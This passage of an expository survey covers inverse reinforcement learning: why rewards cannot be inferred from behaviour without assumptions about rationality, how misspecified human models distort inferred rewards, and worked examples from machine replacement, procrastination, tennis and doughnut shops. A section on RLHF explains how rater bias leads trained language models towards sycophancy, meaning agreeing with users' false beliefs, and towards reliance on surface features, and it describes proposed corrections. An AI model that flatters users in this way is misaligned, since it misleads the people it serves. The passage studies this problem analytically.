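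Requiring only the reward to be simple would favour the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, while requiring only the planner to be simple would favour the greedy one. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but would still allow mixtures of them, such as an owner who is indifferent about good machines and greedy about worn ones.

A more promising criticism is that the indifferent planner explains nothing, because it contains a copy of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If the shortest program for that behaviour calculates what the owner wants and then plans how to get it, a researcher could find both the wants and the planning by inspecting the program. This may be a good idea, but the researcher would no longer be inferring wants from behaviour alone.

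Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with Alice, a poker player who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice may want to win and have calculated the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could distinguish them by checking whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether her rule was to call when that chance was above or below a half. With a human brain, they would first have to work out which activity represents the chance of winning.

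### Planners from a limited class

The theorem applies only if the researcher allows every planner, including the one that ignores the reward. With a smaller class of planners, the researcher can sometimes learn about the reward from behaviour. If the owner follows the softmax rule at a noise scale of 1 and only his discount factor is unknown, the reward for keeping a good machine is 3.58 whatever the discount factor, and the reward for replacing is between −0.69 and 1.39. An unknown noise scale would multiply both rewards by the same positive number, which would not change their signs.

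How much information survives depends on which freedoms remain. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studied people who compare two options, such as two answers from an AI system. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing A over B are

default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

where the default is a tendency to choose one option regardless of its merits, such as the first one shown. Suppose that a person chooses A 73% of the time, which means log odds of 1. B could still be better by 5, if the attention is 1 and the default favours A by 6. Xing proved that if both attention and defaults can differ from pair to pair, any rewards at all fit the data, which is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

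If there are no defaults, A must be the better option, because attention cannot be negative. It could be better by 10 with an attention of 0.1, or by 0.1 with an attention of 10. Assuming there are no defaults is therefore enough to recover which option the person prefers, but not how strongly. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* studies a similarly limited class of models, and one of its results about utility also needs a further assumption, that the person has correct beliefs about the distribution of the random part of a payoff.

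Researchers can also replace the assumption of optimality with a broader one that allows for some forms of bounded rationality. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe a ship's captain who can reach port A, worth 10, by a narrow route through dangerous waters, where a mistake would carry a penalty of 100. The captain is under mental strain and knows he may make mistakes, so he sails to port B, which is worth 5 but leaves room for error. Standard IRL assumes the trip to port B is optimal, so it rules out the captain's true reward function, even with unlimited data. Çelikok and colleagues instead assume that people maximise a concave function of how often they are in each state and take each action. This function can include a penalty for departing from an easy routine. They characterise all the reward functions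 that fit such behaviour, including the true one.

Some departures from rationality make it easier to infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person could go for one of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from this choice. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can learn more. The inference requires knowing how the person plans, but the person doesn't have to plan optimally.

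### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program could learn the planner with a little help. They simulated demonstrators moving around small grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some demonstrators planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, gave too much weight to immediate rewards, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version, making 12 in all.

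The program represented the planner as a neural network and assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on every grid. Shah and colleagues point out that this assumption is not enough, because a demonstrator who maximises a reward everywhere behaves just like one who minimises its opposite everywhere. They therefore tried two additions. In one version, they gave the program the true rewards for 7,000 examples, and it learned the planner from those and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, they gave it no rewards, but the network started out as an optimal planner and then adjusted to the demonstrator.

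To score an inferred reward, they planned optimally for it and calculated what share of the maximum true reward this would obtain.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, with neither addition | 2.6% |

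Without either addition, the program's inferred rewards were almost useless, yet it predicted behaviour better than any other method. When the experimenters moved the walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since a good fit, and even good predictions, show little about the reward when the planner can be almost anything.

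Shah and colleagues nevertheless describe their findings as mixed, because a neural network plans imprecisely. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned planners scored less than 90%. The researchers conclude that this loss is much larger than the gain from learning biases, but their full results support that only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner beat both learned planners for all five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it wrongly assumed near-optimal planning. With noisy demonstrators, its score fell as low as 8.7%, and its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9%.

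The task was also easy, because a program that finds the best square on the grid can score well even with a wrong model of how the demonstrator got there. The experimenters simulated the demonstrators and chose their biases, so the results do not show how well the method would work on people, whose biases may differ from task to task.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot establish them. Perfect optimality is one such assumption. The added assumptions that made the learned planner work are also normative, whether that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the researcher knows the reward in some tasks.

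People make such assumptions constantly. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We infer that he misjudged how long the work would take, not that he wanted to lose sleep and fail. In doing so, we assume that his goal was sensible and his planning was faulty.

More behavioural evidence does not remove the need for these assumptions. The student may say that he meant to finish on time, but speaking is also behaviour, and it reveals what he wanted only if we assume that he is sincere and knows what he wanted. Likewise, if the machine's owner replaces more machines when paid 0.5 per replacement, this suggests that he responds to rewards, but only if we assume that he wants the money.

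People often agree in their judgements of each other, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that humans share normative assumptions. They also cite evidence that the agreement is limited. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Their subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's theories of each other's mistakes may therefore depend partly on their own backgrounds.

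Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is only partly apt, because whether the owner enjoys replacing machines is a fact about him that does not tell anyone what they ought to do. But calling one of his choices a mistake means he should have chosen differently given what he wants, and behaviour alone does not show what he should have chosen.

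### The principle of charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson addressed a similar problem in essays from the 1970s. He imagined an interpreter who knows neither what a speaker believes nor what the speaker's words mean. A speaker who says "it's raining" in bright sunshine may have a false belief, or may use those words to mean that it is sunny. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which requires the interpreter to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He thought that without this assumption we could not attribute beliefs to anyone.

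David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974) is closer to the problem of planners and rewards because it also covers desires. Lewis supposes we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Under Lewis's version of charity, Karl should believe and want roughly what we would in his place. Under a separate "rationalization principle", Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

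The rationalization principle excludes two of the degenerate pairs. An owner who wants nothing has no reason to replace a machine, and an owner who hates everything he does has reasons not to do it. The principle does not exclude the greedy owner, who is perfectly rational and wants only to perform the actions he performs. The principle of charity excludes him, because we would not have that desire in his place. Presuming rationality is therefore not enough to make an inferred reward believable, and researchers also need some idea of what people are likely to want.

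For Armstrong and Mindermann, a person has a true reward function, and the danger is that an observer will infer the wrong one. Davidson and Lewis instead regard charity as part of what it means to have beliefs and desires, so on their view it makes no sense to say that someone might want the opposite of everything he has ever pursued. This is a good answer to the reversed planner, but it does not settle whether the machine's owner dislikes replacing machines or enjoys it, since both preferences are intelligible.

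### How much rationality must one presume?

Lewis hoped to state the rationalization principle in terms of decision theory, so that Karl always takes the option with the highest expected utility given his beliefs. The reasons for charity do not require Karl to be optimal in this sense. Davidson wrote about people who act against their own better judgement, and argued that we can recognise such lapses only in people who mostly act reasonably. We can call the commuter's slow route a mistake because other things she does, such as hurrying when she is late, show that she wants to arrive quickly.

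How much rationality a researcher must assume depends on the question. In the machine example, suppose again that replacing earns the same in both states.

| What the researcher presumes about the owner | What follows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| He takes the better action more often | Running a good machine earns more than running a worn one |
| He follows the softmax rule with a noise scale of 1 | It earns 3.58 more |
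| He also gives next period more than two thirds of the weight of this one | Replacing costs him something |
| He gives it exactly nine tenths | Replacing costs him 0.49 |

A researcher who knows only that the discount factor is above 2/3 can conclude that replacement is a cost. If a period is a month, this is a mild assumption, because an owner with a lower discount factor would value a reward a year away at less than 1% of the same reward today. If a period is ten years, many sensible people would have a discount factor below 2/3.

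## What a false assumption of rationality does to the inferred reward

An inference can give a definite answer and still be wrong. If the machine's owner ignores the future and enjoys replacing machines, a researcher who assumes that he looks ahead will wrongly conclude that he dislikes replacing them. The error comes from misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed and the true relation of reward to behaviour.

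### The procrastinator

In an essay on misspecified IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a utility of −1, and finishing brings a later reward that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. The researcher has to infer the size of this reward. An optimal planner would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting only reduces the reward. If Alice relaxes on the first day, a researcher who assumes that she is optimal will conclude that the reward for finishing is too small to make up for the work.

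But Alice may care a great deal about the task. Suppose that finishing is worth 3, each day of delay lowers that by 0.05, and she gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day. Working on the first day is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Working tomorrow is worth half of (3 − 1 − 0.05), or 0.975, because she now counts the work at half weight too. So she waits, intending to work tomorrow, and decides the same way every day until the last. By then the reward has fallen to 2.6 and she can't postpone any longer. Working is worth −1 + 1.3 = 0.3, so she does it.

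Steinhardt and Evans applied two models to a record like this. One assumed that Alice was optimal apart from softmax noise of unknown size. The other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, which can make people abandon their own plans as Alice does. After Alice had waited six days, the first model implied with great confidence that she did not care about the task. When she finished it on the last day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as noise. The second model never implied with confidence that she didn't care.

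A helper who trusted the first model on day six might cancel the task, depriving Alice of something she wants. One who understood her inconsistency would instead give her an earlier deadline. If the task were due on the first day, she would do it then and avoid the 0.4 loss from delay.

The same mistake can reverse an inferred preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated someone who went to a doughnut shop on two trips and a vegetarian café on a third. A model without time inconsistency implied that this person preferred doughnuts. A model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. In a related experiment, 120 people rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for why a walker who had chosen the café on earlier trips ended up at the doughnut shop. This suggests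 that people naturally make this inference, though their judgements could be wrong too.

### Eight simulated biases

Measuring how much such mistakes matter requires knowing the true reward, which is hard to establish for real people. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan therefore simulated eight kinds of departure from optimal planning. Some simulated people chose partly at random, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others were too optimistic or misjudged their control over events. The researchers created 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They observed up to 30 actions at a time and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward function.

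They scored each inference by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. This measure distinguishes uninformative observations from misleading ones. If two rewards are equally likely beforehand, the log loss starts at 0.69. An uninformative observation leaves it there, while one that raises the probability of the wrong reward to 99% increases the log loss to 4.6.

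When the researchers used the correct model of each bias, seven of the eight biases could, at some strength and with enough data, make behaviour more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour. Noisy choices, for example, show how much better one option is than another, whereas a perfect optimiser always takes the better one.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if their reward put enough weight on speed.

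| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss (a pure guess scores 1.386) | Similarity of a single estimated reward to the true one (1 = same direction) | Share of the best possible return from using that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 98% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 86% |

The last row also shows that a poor estimate of the reward can still lead to fairly good driving. A study that scores only the resulting behaviour may therefore miss large errors about what the driver wants.

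These benefits require the right model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues instead assumed that everyone was noisily rational, the harm was far larger than the differences between biases, and the results could be worse than making no inference at all. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a better one lay beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would infer that the nearby reward was nearly as good as the distant one, or better.

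The model of the bias did not have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited number of planning steps, worked better than ignoring short-sightedness. But the researchers knew which bias they had simulated, and someone who studies real people has to identify it.

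### Which departures a model tolerates

Simulations cover only the biases that researchers think of. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) instead asked which departures from an assumed planner can never lead to a wrong reward. Suppose a researcher assumes planner f, but the person has true reward R₂ and uses planner g. The researcher observes the policy g(R₂) and infers a reward R₁ for which f(R₁) matches it. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if R₁ and R₂ are equivalent whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂). They also require that f and g differ, that assuming f leads to a reward equivalent to the true one when f is the correct planner, and that g never produces a policy that is impossible under f.

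They used two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires both rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed planner | Departures that keep the optimal policies right | Departures that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Softmax over a perfect optimiser's values (Boltzmann) | Any behaviour that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely | A wrong noise scale |
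| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

A researcher who assumes perfect optimality treats the actions a person takes as exactly the best ones, so any departure from optimality changes the inferred set of best actions. The Boltzmann model is much more tolerant under the weaker standard, because people don't have to follow the softmax formula as long as they take the best action most often. This is a good reason to prefer it to perfect optimality, but the model doesn't tolerate errors as frequent as those of the commuter who takes the slower route every morning, or of Alice, who makes the worse choice on eight days out of nine.

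The maximum-entropy model lacks this tolerance because an agent that values randomness can, most of the time, take an action that a perfect optimiser would avoid. Suppose that action A leads to a state with one option, worth 1, and action B leads to a state with ten options, each worth 0. A perfect optimiser takes A. At a noise scale of 1, the state after B has a soft value of ln 10, or 2.30, compared with 1 for the state after A, so the maximum-entropy agent usually takes B.

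None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard, except in environments where the mistake cannot make a difference. Skalse and Abate found the result for discount factors surprising, because researchers often choose them somewhat arbitrarily. They said a nearly correct discount factor would presumably still give similar optimal policies.

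### How far a small error can spread

Their later work showed that there is no such guarantee. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of an error as well as its presence. The ordinary distance between two rewards is a poor measure of this size. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing what the person prefers. A tiny reward is also close to its exact opposite, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate removed the effects of shaping, scaled each reward to the same length and took half the remaining distance. The result is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite orders.

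If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the standard models provably cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 in the inferred reward. At an error of 0.5, the inferred and true rewards point 60 degrees apart.

In the machine example, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9, but the researcher assumes 0.89. One reward function that fits perfectly under this assumption has a reward of about 890 for replacing a worn machine and a penalty of about 1,000 for keeping a good one. At a discount factor of 0.89, next period's penalty is worth 890 now and cancels the reward for replacement. At 0.9 it is worth 900, so the owner loses 10 by replacing a worn machine and then keeping the new one. A program that used this reward function with the correct discount factor would never replace a machine.

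Wrong transition probabilities can have the same effect if the reward depends on the next state. A researcher who assumes that replacements never fail can assign a reward of 1,000 to a failed replacement without changing any prediction. If one replacement in a hundred actually fails, that reward adds 10 to the average reward for replacing.

Few researchers would accept rewards like these. If they assume that replacing earns the same in both states, using 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes the inferred reward for replacing only from −0.49 to −0.46. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restrictions like this one may avoid their negative results, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction. The results therefore describe the worst case among all rewards that fit, and do not show that a typical estimate will be this bad.

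Skalse and Abate also proved that no guarantee is possible if the observed policy is slightly wrong, whether from a small bias or too few observations. This is partly because someone who barely prefers good machines behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers worn ones. Their measure scales both preferences to the same length, so confusing them counts as the largest possible error, even though someone with such a weak preference would lose little from the confusion.

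*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. If rewards are bounded and the expert behaves exactly as someone with a slightly different reward would, the inferred reward transfers to new environments about as well as the reward that explains the expert's behaviour. This condition suits an expert who is slightly mistaken about the task, but not Alice, because her delays would be optimal only if finishing were worth less than 1 to her, and it is actually worth 3.

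### When a better model gives a better reward

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether improving a model of human behaviour always improves the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Their first theorem is a negative result for problems where actions vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any record of behaviour and any assumed model, some human policy is extremely close to the model in every state and makes each recorded action the most likely one, yet leads to a large error in the inferred reward. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards.

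The proof gives the human policy sharp changes in probability at exactly the recorded actions. For example, a driver might be unusually likely to turn the wheel by exactly the angles in the data, but not by slightly different angles. These spikes are so narrow that they hardly affect the overall distribution, but every action in the researcher's data falls on one. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider this unlikely in practice.

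Their second theorem bounds the error in the inferred reward when both the true and the assumed policy are strongly log-concave, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The average squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the error in the model, measured as the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states the person visits.

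The bound can still be loose. Suppose someone chooses between two options by the softmax rule, and the only unknown is how much better one is. If the possible rewards never make either option more than 80% likely, c is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the multiplier is 12.5. If they can make an option 99% likely, c is about 0.01 and the multiplier is about 200. Near-certain choices give little information about the size of the difference, so a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

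Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed model of a person relate to errors in the inferred reward, using three small grid worlds and three versions of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. They simulated people who underestimated randomness, were short-sighted, misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. Small errors in the model went with small errors in the reward. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the model improved.

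This evidence is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. In Lunar Lander, the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The assumed model also moved directly towards the right answer, whereas psychologists who correct one bias at a time may not improve their models so smoothly. Skalse and Abate add that Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false. They also point out that Hong and colleagues did not establish how often strong log-concavity holds.

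The result for people who are still learning does not extend to every learner either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers the case where a researcher knows only that a person's average loss from suboptimal choices eventually approaches zero. In general, the researcher can then infer the best action in each state from the person's behaviour, but not how the other actions compare. Guaranteeing more than this requires a further assumption, such as that the person learns to choose by the softmax rule.

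### Right predictions from the wrong reward

Steinhardt and Evans show that a false model can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong reward. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal, but gets two days wrong because of minor errors, predicts only 98%. Choosing the more accurate model therefore means choosing the wrong reward. More detailed predictions, such as how the person works as well as whether they work, might favour the right model. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but note that simpler models sometimes predict better even then. For example, models that treated language as a chain of words had long predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical structure.

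How much the error matters depends on the purpose, as with Friedman's "as if" argument. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imitating someone does not require knowing the person's true reward, but understanding what the person wants does. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A shop that orders cigarettes can safely assume that this customer likes smoking, but a doctor who assumed it would give bad advice.

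### Human comparisons of language-model answers

Developers of language models now rely on an assumption of noisy rationality when they train on human judgements. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, to these choices and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry formula as the basis of the most common way to fit the reward model:

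P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the softmax rule for two options at a noise scale of 1, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt. The rater doesn't have to plan ahead, but still has to choose the better answer more often than the worse one.

The formula can conflict with the data only when raters compare at least three answers. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that human preferences sometimes form cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because different qualities matter in different comparisons. Raters also disagree with each other, and finding the mix of preferences among them requires rankings of three or more answers, not just comparisons of two.

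*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the formula as a local approximation that is useful because it simplifies training, not as a claim that human values follow a logistic curve. This defence is fair when errors are random. If raters prefer the better answer 80% of the time when they pay attention, but choose at random in a fifth of comparisons, they prefer it 74% of the time overall. The difference in scores falls from 1.39 to 1.05, but the better answer still scores higher.

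Systematic errors are different because they change which answers score highest. For example, a rater may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn shifts in judgement caused by the rater's temporary state. In its worked example, such a shift raises the probability that raters prefer one answer from 0.50 to 0.53, which adds 0.12 to the difference in scores. That is small for one pair, but a shift that recurs across many prompts consistently favours one style of answer.

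Training can then amplify the advantage. Suppose the bias favours answers that agree with the user, and the language model agrees half the time before training. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.12/0.1), or 3.3, so the trained model agrees 77% of the time. A shift of 3 percentage points in the raters' preference for agreement has become a shift of 27 points in the model's behaviour.

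Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a general analysis of this mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. They show that, to a first approximation, training increases sycophancy if answers that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than answers that do not, and they work out when bias among raters creates this gap. In their computational experiments, gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they considered.

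A reward model that predicts raters' choices well may do so partly by predicting their mistakes. Because developers also use the model as a training target, this weakens the defence that the formula is only a useful approximation. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that rely on surface features of answers. These features do predict which answers people chose in the training data, so learning them improves the predictions but makes the scores a worse guide to quality.

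Both studies propose corrections. *Patterning in Practice* gives some comparisons more weight than others and retrains the reward model, while Shapira and colleagues subtract just enough from the scores of agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from increasing. Each correction requires the normative assumption that the raters' preference for a certain style or for agreement is a mistake and not part of what they want.

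## Estimating the limits of rationality from data

A researcher who suspects that people make a particular mistake can include it in the model and estimate its size together with the reward. This approach falls between assuming optimal choice and leaving the planner unspecified. The researcher chooses the form of the planner, for example by assuming that people give too much weight to the present, and the data determine only the size of that bias. The method works if the mistake and the reward affect some part of the data differently.

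| Limit | What the researcher assumes | What the data determine | What separates the limit from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Good planning and a known reward | Believed probabilities | The reward comes from another source |
| Impatience | Correct beliefs | Discount factor and rewards | Events that change future rewards but not present ones |
| Present bias | The shape of discounting | Its strength, and tastes | Plans that people make and then abandon |
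| Costly attention | The best use of attention | Price of information, and rewards | Changes in the stakes and in how common each state is |
| Limited calculation | The method of calculation | Number of steps, and goals | Easy and hard versions of the same task |

### Known rewards and unknown beliefs

Suppose a researcher learned a machine owner's rewards in years when replacement always worked. The owner earned 3.58 for keeping a good machine, 0 for keeping a worn one, and −0.49 for replacing either. Later, only half of replacements work, as in the earlier example. An owner who knew this would replace 66% of worn machines and 5% of good ones, but this owner replaces 73% and 7%. At a discount factor of 0.9, those choices imply that he thinks 70% of replacements work.

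The researcher could not have inferred this optimism about new machines without knowing the rewards. The same choices also fit an owner who correctly puts the chance at 50% but hardly minds replacing machines, with a reward of −0.06 for doing so.

The reward is easier to establish in professional tennis. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied whether the world's best players serve in the best direction: to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. One player serves throughout a service game, and wins it by taking at least four points and at least two more than the receiver. In the model, the server's only reward is winning the game. The server has beliefs about the chance that a serve in each direction lands in, and the chance of winning the rally if it does. Both chances can depend on the score and on the direction of recent serves.

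The recorded outcomes show how often each kind of serve succeeds, and the server's choices suggest how often he thinks it does. Anderson and colleagues first described outcomes and choices separately, using 32 parameters for the outcomes and 12 for the choices. They then fitted models in which one set of 32 parameters had to explain both, plus one parameter for the noise scale. The resulting beliefs are roughly those that would make the server's choices sensible while staying as close as possible to the real outcomes. Their distance from the real outcomes measures how distorted they are.

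Anderson and colleagues also estimated how far ahead servers plan. In one model the server tries to win the whole game, in another only the current point, and in a third only the current serve, ignoring the second serve he gets if he misses. They compared the models for ten pairings of elite men using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes each parameter. The model of planning for the point ranked first in four pairings, the serve in three and the game in one. The flexible description ranked first in the other two.

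The model in which the server plans for the whole game usually fitted the choices only if the server was implausibly pessimistic. For Andy Murray serving to Novak Djokovic, this model implied that Murray would win 58% of his service games, but he actually won 72%. The model in which the server plans for the point also gave 72%.

Anderson and colleagues then used the probabilities estimated from outcomes to calculate the best serve directions. Rafael Nadal would have raised his share of service games won against Djokovic from 71% to about 92%. Gains this large are possible because small gains on each point accumulate over a game. If points are independent, a server who wins 55% of them instead of 50% wins 62% of games instead of 50%. Most of the loss from serving suboptimally comes from what servers believe, and little comes from short-sightedness. Roger Federer would have won 87.7% of games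 against Djokovic by planning for the whole game and 87.0% by planning for each point, compared with 81.8% under his estimated actual strategy.

Anderson and colleagues calculated these figures as if the receiver would not react. They expect that he would, and advise players against adopting the calculated strategies unchanged. The calculation also favours whichever direction happened to do well in the sample, so they drew 500 alternative sets of probabilities around their estimates and found that the calculated strategy still did better. They acknowledge that players may know things about their health or stamina that are not in the records, and say the ultimate test would be a field experiment.

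Other economists doubt that servers are making a mistake. If a server mixes directions optimally, each direction he uses should win equally often, since otherwise he should use the better one more. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit this prediction very closely. Anderson and colleagues argue that tests based on single points miss small differences that add up over a game.

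Even in tennis, the reward may not be fully known. A server may want to spare a sore shoulder, or may enjoy winning with an ace. If he would give up two percentage points of his chance of winning to hit a serve he likes, the model will estimate that he overrates that serve by about two points.

### The discount factor

Earlier calculations set the owner's discount factor at 0.9 because any value could fit his choice frequencies. To estimate it, a researcher needs a variable that affects the future but not present rewards. Economists call the assumption that the variable does not affect present rewards an exclusion restriction.

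An announcement can serve this purpose. Suppose replacements are reliable again and the supplier promises to pay 2 for every replacement from next period on. The reward for replacing a machine today is unchanged, but waiting becomes more attractive. In the period of the announcement, an owner who ignores the future still replaces 80% of worn machines, while one with a discount factor of 0.5 replaces 71% and one with a discount factor of 0.9 replaces 65%. Because the payment is a known amount, all the rewards that fit the owner's earlier choices at a given discount factor lead to the same prediction.

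Rawat and Rust cite Abbring and Daljord (2020), who showed that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor if people's beliefs are correct. This condition matters because an owner who missed the announcement would go on replacing 80% of worn machines, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that he does not care about the future at all. Rawat and Rust also cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who showed that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both their rewards and their discount factors.

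### Present bias and false beliefs

Someone who discounts future rewards by a constant factor per period makes consistent plans. Evans and colleagues instead used hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where a larger k means a stronger bias. Someone who discounts this way may take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. Economists call such people naive if they expect to stick to their present plans, and sophisticated if they foresee that they won't.

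Abandoned plans contain information about both tastes and bias. Suppose one doughnut shop is two minutes away, and an identical one is three minutes away, on the road to a vegetarian café five minutes away. A walker takes that road and stops at the second shop for doughnuts. If he had wanted doughnuts from the start, he would have gone to the nearer shop. So he must have preferred the café when he set out, and changed his mind when he reached the second shop.

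Let the café be worth u times as much as a doughnut, and suppose for now that he makes no random errors and knows where everything is. When he set out, the café must have been worth more to him than the nearer doughnuts:

u/(1 + 5k) > 1/(1 + 2k)

At the door, the doughnuts were immediate and the café was still two minutes away, so

u/(1 + 2k) < 1

Both conditions can hold only if k is greater than ¼. If k is 1, the café is worth between two and three times as much as a doughnut. A single walk therefore puts a lower limit on his bias towards the present and shows that he values the café more than a doughnut, even though he ate doughnuts.

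Random errors weaken this inference. Evans and colleagues allowed for them by using Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to combinations of tastes, beliefs, bias and noise. When they gave high noise a lower prior probability, the probability that the person in their doughnut-shop example preferred the café rose above the original 0.59.

False beliefs can also explain behaviour that looks like self-control. Suppose a walker reaches the café by a long route that avoids the second doughnut shop. He may be a sophisticated person avoiding temptation. But if the route also leads towards a noodle shop that has closed, he may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. In the model, the route is evidence that he likes noodles only if he thought the shop was open. Observing the same walk again would not distinguish these explanations, but telling him that the shop is closed and observing his next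 route might.

### The price of attention

Rawat and Rust describe how Hoiles and colleagues (2020) modelled people who comment on YouTube videos. In the model, a person first chooses an attention policy, which sets the probability of perceiving each signal in each true state, and then acts on the signal. The observed choices are a mixture of the actions taken after different signals.

The example of the owner who must inspect each machine in a large fleet shows what kind of data could separate the reward from the price of information. Multiplying his odds of keeping good machines by his odds of replacing worn ones gives 36 and cancels out his general tendency to keep machines. Under Matějka and McKay's formula, the natural logarithm of this product, 3.58, is the total advantage of acting correctly in both states divided by the price of information. The advantage is therefore 3.58 if the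 price is 1 and 7.17 if the price is 2.

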